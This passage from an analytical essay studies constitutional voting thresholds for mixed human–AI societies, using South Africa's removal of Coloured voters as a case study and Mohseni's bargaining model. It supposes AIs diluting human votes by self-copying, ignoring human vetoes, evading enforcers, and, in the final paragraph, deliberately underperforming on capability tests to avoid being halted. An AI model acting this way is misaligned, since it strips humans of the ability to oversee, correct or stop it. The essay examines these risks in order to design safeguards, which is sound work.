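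| 3 | 84% | 32% |
| 4 | 24% | 91% |
| 5 | 11% | 91% |

Majority rule is not self-stable here, because all three AI blocs would prefer a two-vote rule and have the three votes needed to adopt it. A two-vote rule would not last either, because the two human blocs could vote to raise the threshold. If a change needed all five votes, every bloc would agree to lower the threshold to four, since even the human blocs do very slightly better with four. The four-vote rule would last because only the three AI blocs want to lower it.

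A constitution can also use one rule for ordinary business and another for changing that rule. In this society, majority rule for ordinary business would survive if changing it took four votes, because three blocs want a lower threshold, two want a higher one, and neither group has four votes. Barbera and Jackson prove that self-stable constitutions always exist, but the familiar combination of majority rule with a two-thirds requirement for amendments can be unstable in some societies. The published version, *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), calls the use of one rule for both purposes "dangerously simplistic".

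Stability also depends on who the members are. If an AI bloc replaced one of the human blocs, the four AI blocs would have enough votes to end the four-vote rule, and they would benefit from lowering the threshold to three. A constitution that was self-stable when humans and AIs adopted it could therefore become unstable as AIs spread. The calculation also assumes that blocs form their opinions independently. AIs that always wanted the same changes would not need to lower a majority threshold, because their three votes would already meet it.

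A high threshold is of little use if members can change it by an easier route. Barbera and Jackson give the example of California, where school bonds needed two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement through a ballot proposition. In 2000, Proposition 39 passed with 53.4% of the vote and lowered the requirement to 55%.

### South Africa's entrenched franchise

South Africa's government exploited a gap of this kind in a voting threshold to remove Coloured voters from the common roll. "Coloured" was the official term for a group made up mainly of people of mixed ancestry. In the Cape Colony, men of any race could vote if they met property or income requirements and, later, passed a literacy test. When the Cape joined three other colonies to form the Union of South Africa in 1910, its delegates secured protection for this franchise. Under the South Africa Act,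 Parliament could disqualify Cape voters on grounds of race only if both houses sat together and two-thirds of all their members agreed. The same procedure protected the equal status of the two official languages and the amendment rule itself.

Parliament first weakened the protected vote without amending the clause. In 1930 it gave the vote to white women, and in 1931 it removed the property and literacy requirements for white men. No Black or Coloured man lost his vote, but their votes counted for less. AIs with the right to copy themselves could dilute human votes in the same way, even if the constitution forbade taking away any human's vote.

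In 1936 South Africa's Parliament voted 169 to 11, at a joint sitting, to remove African voters in the Cape from the common roll. Afterwards they could elect only three representatives to the lower house, all of whom had to be white. The two-thirds majority required for the change did not protect them because the main white parties had agreed on it.

The white parties disagreed about Coloured voters. Most of these voters supported the opposition, and they could affect the result in several Cape seats. The National Party, which had come to power in 1948, passed an act in 1951 to put them on a separate roll as well. It lacked a two-thirds majority, so it used the ordinary procedure, arguing that Parliament had been free to ignore the old restriction since Britain recognised its full legislative independence in 1931.

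In March 1952 the Appellate Division, the country's highest court, unanimously held that the act was invalid. The government responded with a second act, which made all members of Parliament into a "High Court of Parliament" with power to overturn such rulings. The opposition boycotted this body, which reversed the judgment in August. In November the Appellate Division struck down the second act because the new body was still Parliament and not a court.

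The government won the 1953 election but again failed to get a two-thirds majority at joint sittings in 1953 and 1954. In 1955 it got around this requirement by changing the composition of the Senate, which the South Africa Act did not protect from an ordinary majority. Parliament increased the Senate from 48 members to 89 and changed how senators were elected, which gave the National Party 77 seats. It also enlarged the bench that would hear constitutional cases to eleven judges.

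| | Joint sitting in 1954 | Joint sitting in 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of both houses | 207 | 248 |
| Votes needed for two-thirds | 138 | 166 |
| Votes for removing Coloured voters | Fewer than 138 | 174 |

The extra senators raised the number of votes needed by 28, but together with the new method of election, they gave the government at least 37 more votes. In February 1956 the joint sitting approved the separate roll and ended the special protection of the Cape franchise. The enlarged court upheld the result ten to one. Coloured voters could then elect four white representatives to the lower house, until legislation in 1968 abolished those seats.

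The entrenched clause delayed the change by about five years, even though the government controlled the army and police throughout. The government lost in court twice and did not enforce its law anyway. The dispute also gave white opponents a cause, and thousands of war veterans marched in defence of the constitution, but they could not win an election on the issue. They also could not prevent another attempt, and the government used the time to find a legal route.

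When Parliament removed the special protection for Coloured voters, it kept the one for the two official languages. English and Afrikaans speakers each had a large share of white votes and a reason to defend the language clause. The same procedure had protected both groups of rights, but a large enough majority could remove one and keep the other. AIs with the votes to amend a constitution could likewise keep the clauses that protected AIs from each other and delete those that protected humans.

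A society of humans and AIs could close the gap the South African government used by protecting the size of each chamber, the courts and the definition of a voter as firmly as humans' right to vote. It would have to protect every rule that affects how votes are counted, and AIs might find gaps that human drafters had missed.

### Who enforces the rules

Even a constitution without gaps needs someone to enforce it. In the 2012 version of their paper on constitutions, Acemoglu and colleagues note that a clause requiring unanimous consent is not credible if some group has the power to ignore it. AIs that ran the power grid, the police and the army could disregard a human veto even if they had once promised to respect it.

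Mohseni makes a similar argument against relying on institutions to protect humans who no longer have any leverage. Once AIs had nothing to gain from trading with humans, a law would need an enforcer to bind them. If another AI enforced it, humans would depend on whether that AI cared about them. If the constraint were built into each AI, it would itself be a form of alignment. Even with binding institutions, humans would therefore still need AIs that care about them.

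This is convincing when the AIs are one party, as they are in most of Mohseni's model. With several blocs, an AI might enforce the rules for selfish reasons. In the example above, L would defend the human vote against K because L's own place depended on that vote. But L would defend the humans even without a constitution, as long as it feared K, and a badly chosen threshold could remove that fear. The constitution would help by making clear which act L and the others should resist.

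Rules can also increase the losses from narrowing the coalition. Mohseni accepts that institutions can protect a weak party by making conflict damaging to the strong one. In the earlier example, exchange alone could keep humans at their old standard of living only while the AIs' independence was below 90%. If overriding the constitution disrupted contracts and courts enough that AIs lost 8% of their potential output, the limit would rise to 98%. The protection would shrink if AIs could replace the courts in advance.

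The stronger reply is that rules give humans time and that humans should write them early. Mohseni considers two periods, with humans able to stop the development of more independent AI after the first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that humans now receive 40 units and AIs receive 60. If development continues, AIs will gain bargaining power, and humans will get 20 while AIs get 300. Humans who foresee this will stop development, so the two sides will share 100 units instead of 320. If AIs can commit now to giving humans 45 later, humans will let development continue, and AIs will still get 275.

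Mohseni thinks the commitment is most likely to work if humans secure it while they can still refuse to go on, because it has to bind AIs that may later be able to outwit whoever enforces it. If humans waited, the terms would reflect the AIs' greater bargaining power. Humans could use the time the commitment gave them to learn how to verify that AIs were aligned, improve enforcement, and design AIs whose goals could be satisfied with limited resources. In South Africa, the five-year delay helped the side that already held most of the power. A delay would help AIs just as much if their abilities were growing faster than human oversight.

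Humans would also have to know when to use their power to halt AIs. A constitution might let them halt any AI that scored above a certain level on tests of ability, but Mohseni shows that this would give capable AIs a reason to do badly on purpose. If an AI valued continuing at 100 units and evaluators caught this deception 30% of the time, it would hide its ability whenever it would lose less than 70 units by doing so. An AI that cared about humans might do the same if it also valued continuing, so the deception would not show which AIs were dangerous. Humans would have a better warning if the rule also depended on how much AIs still needed people, which is harder for an AI to conceal by failing a test.
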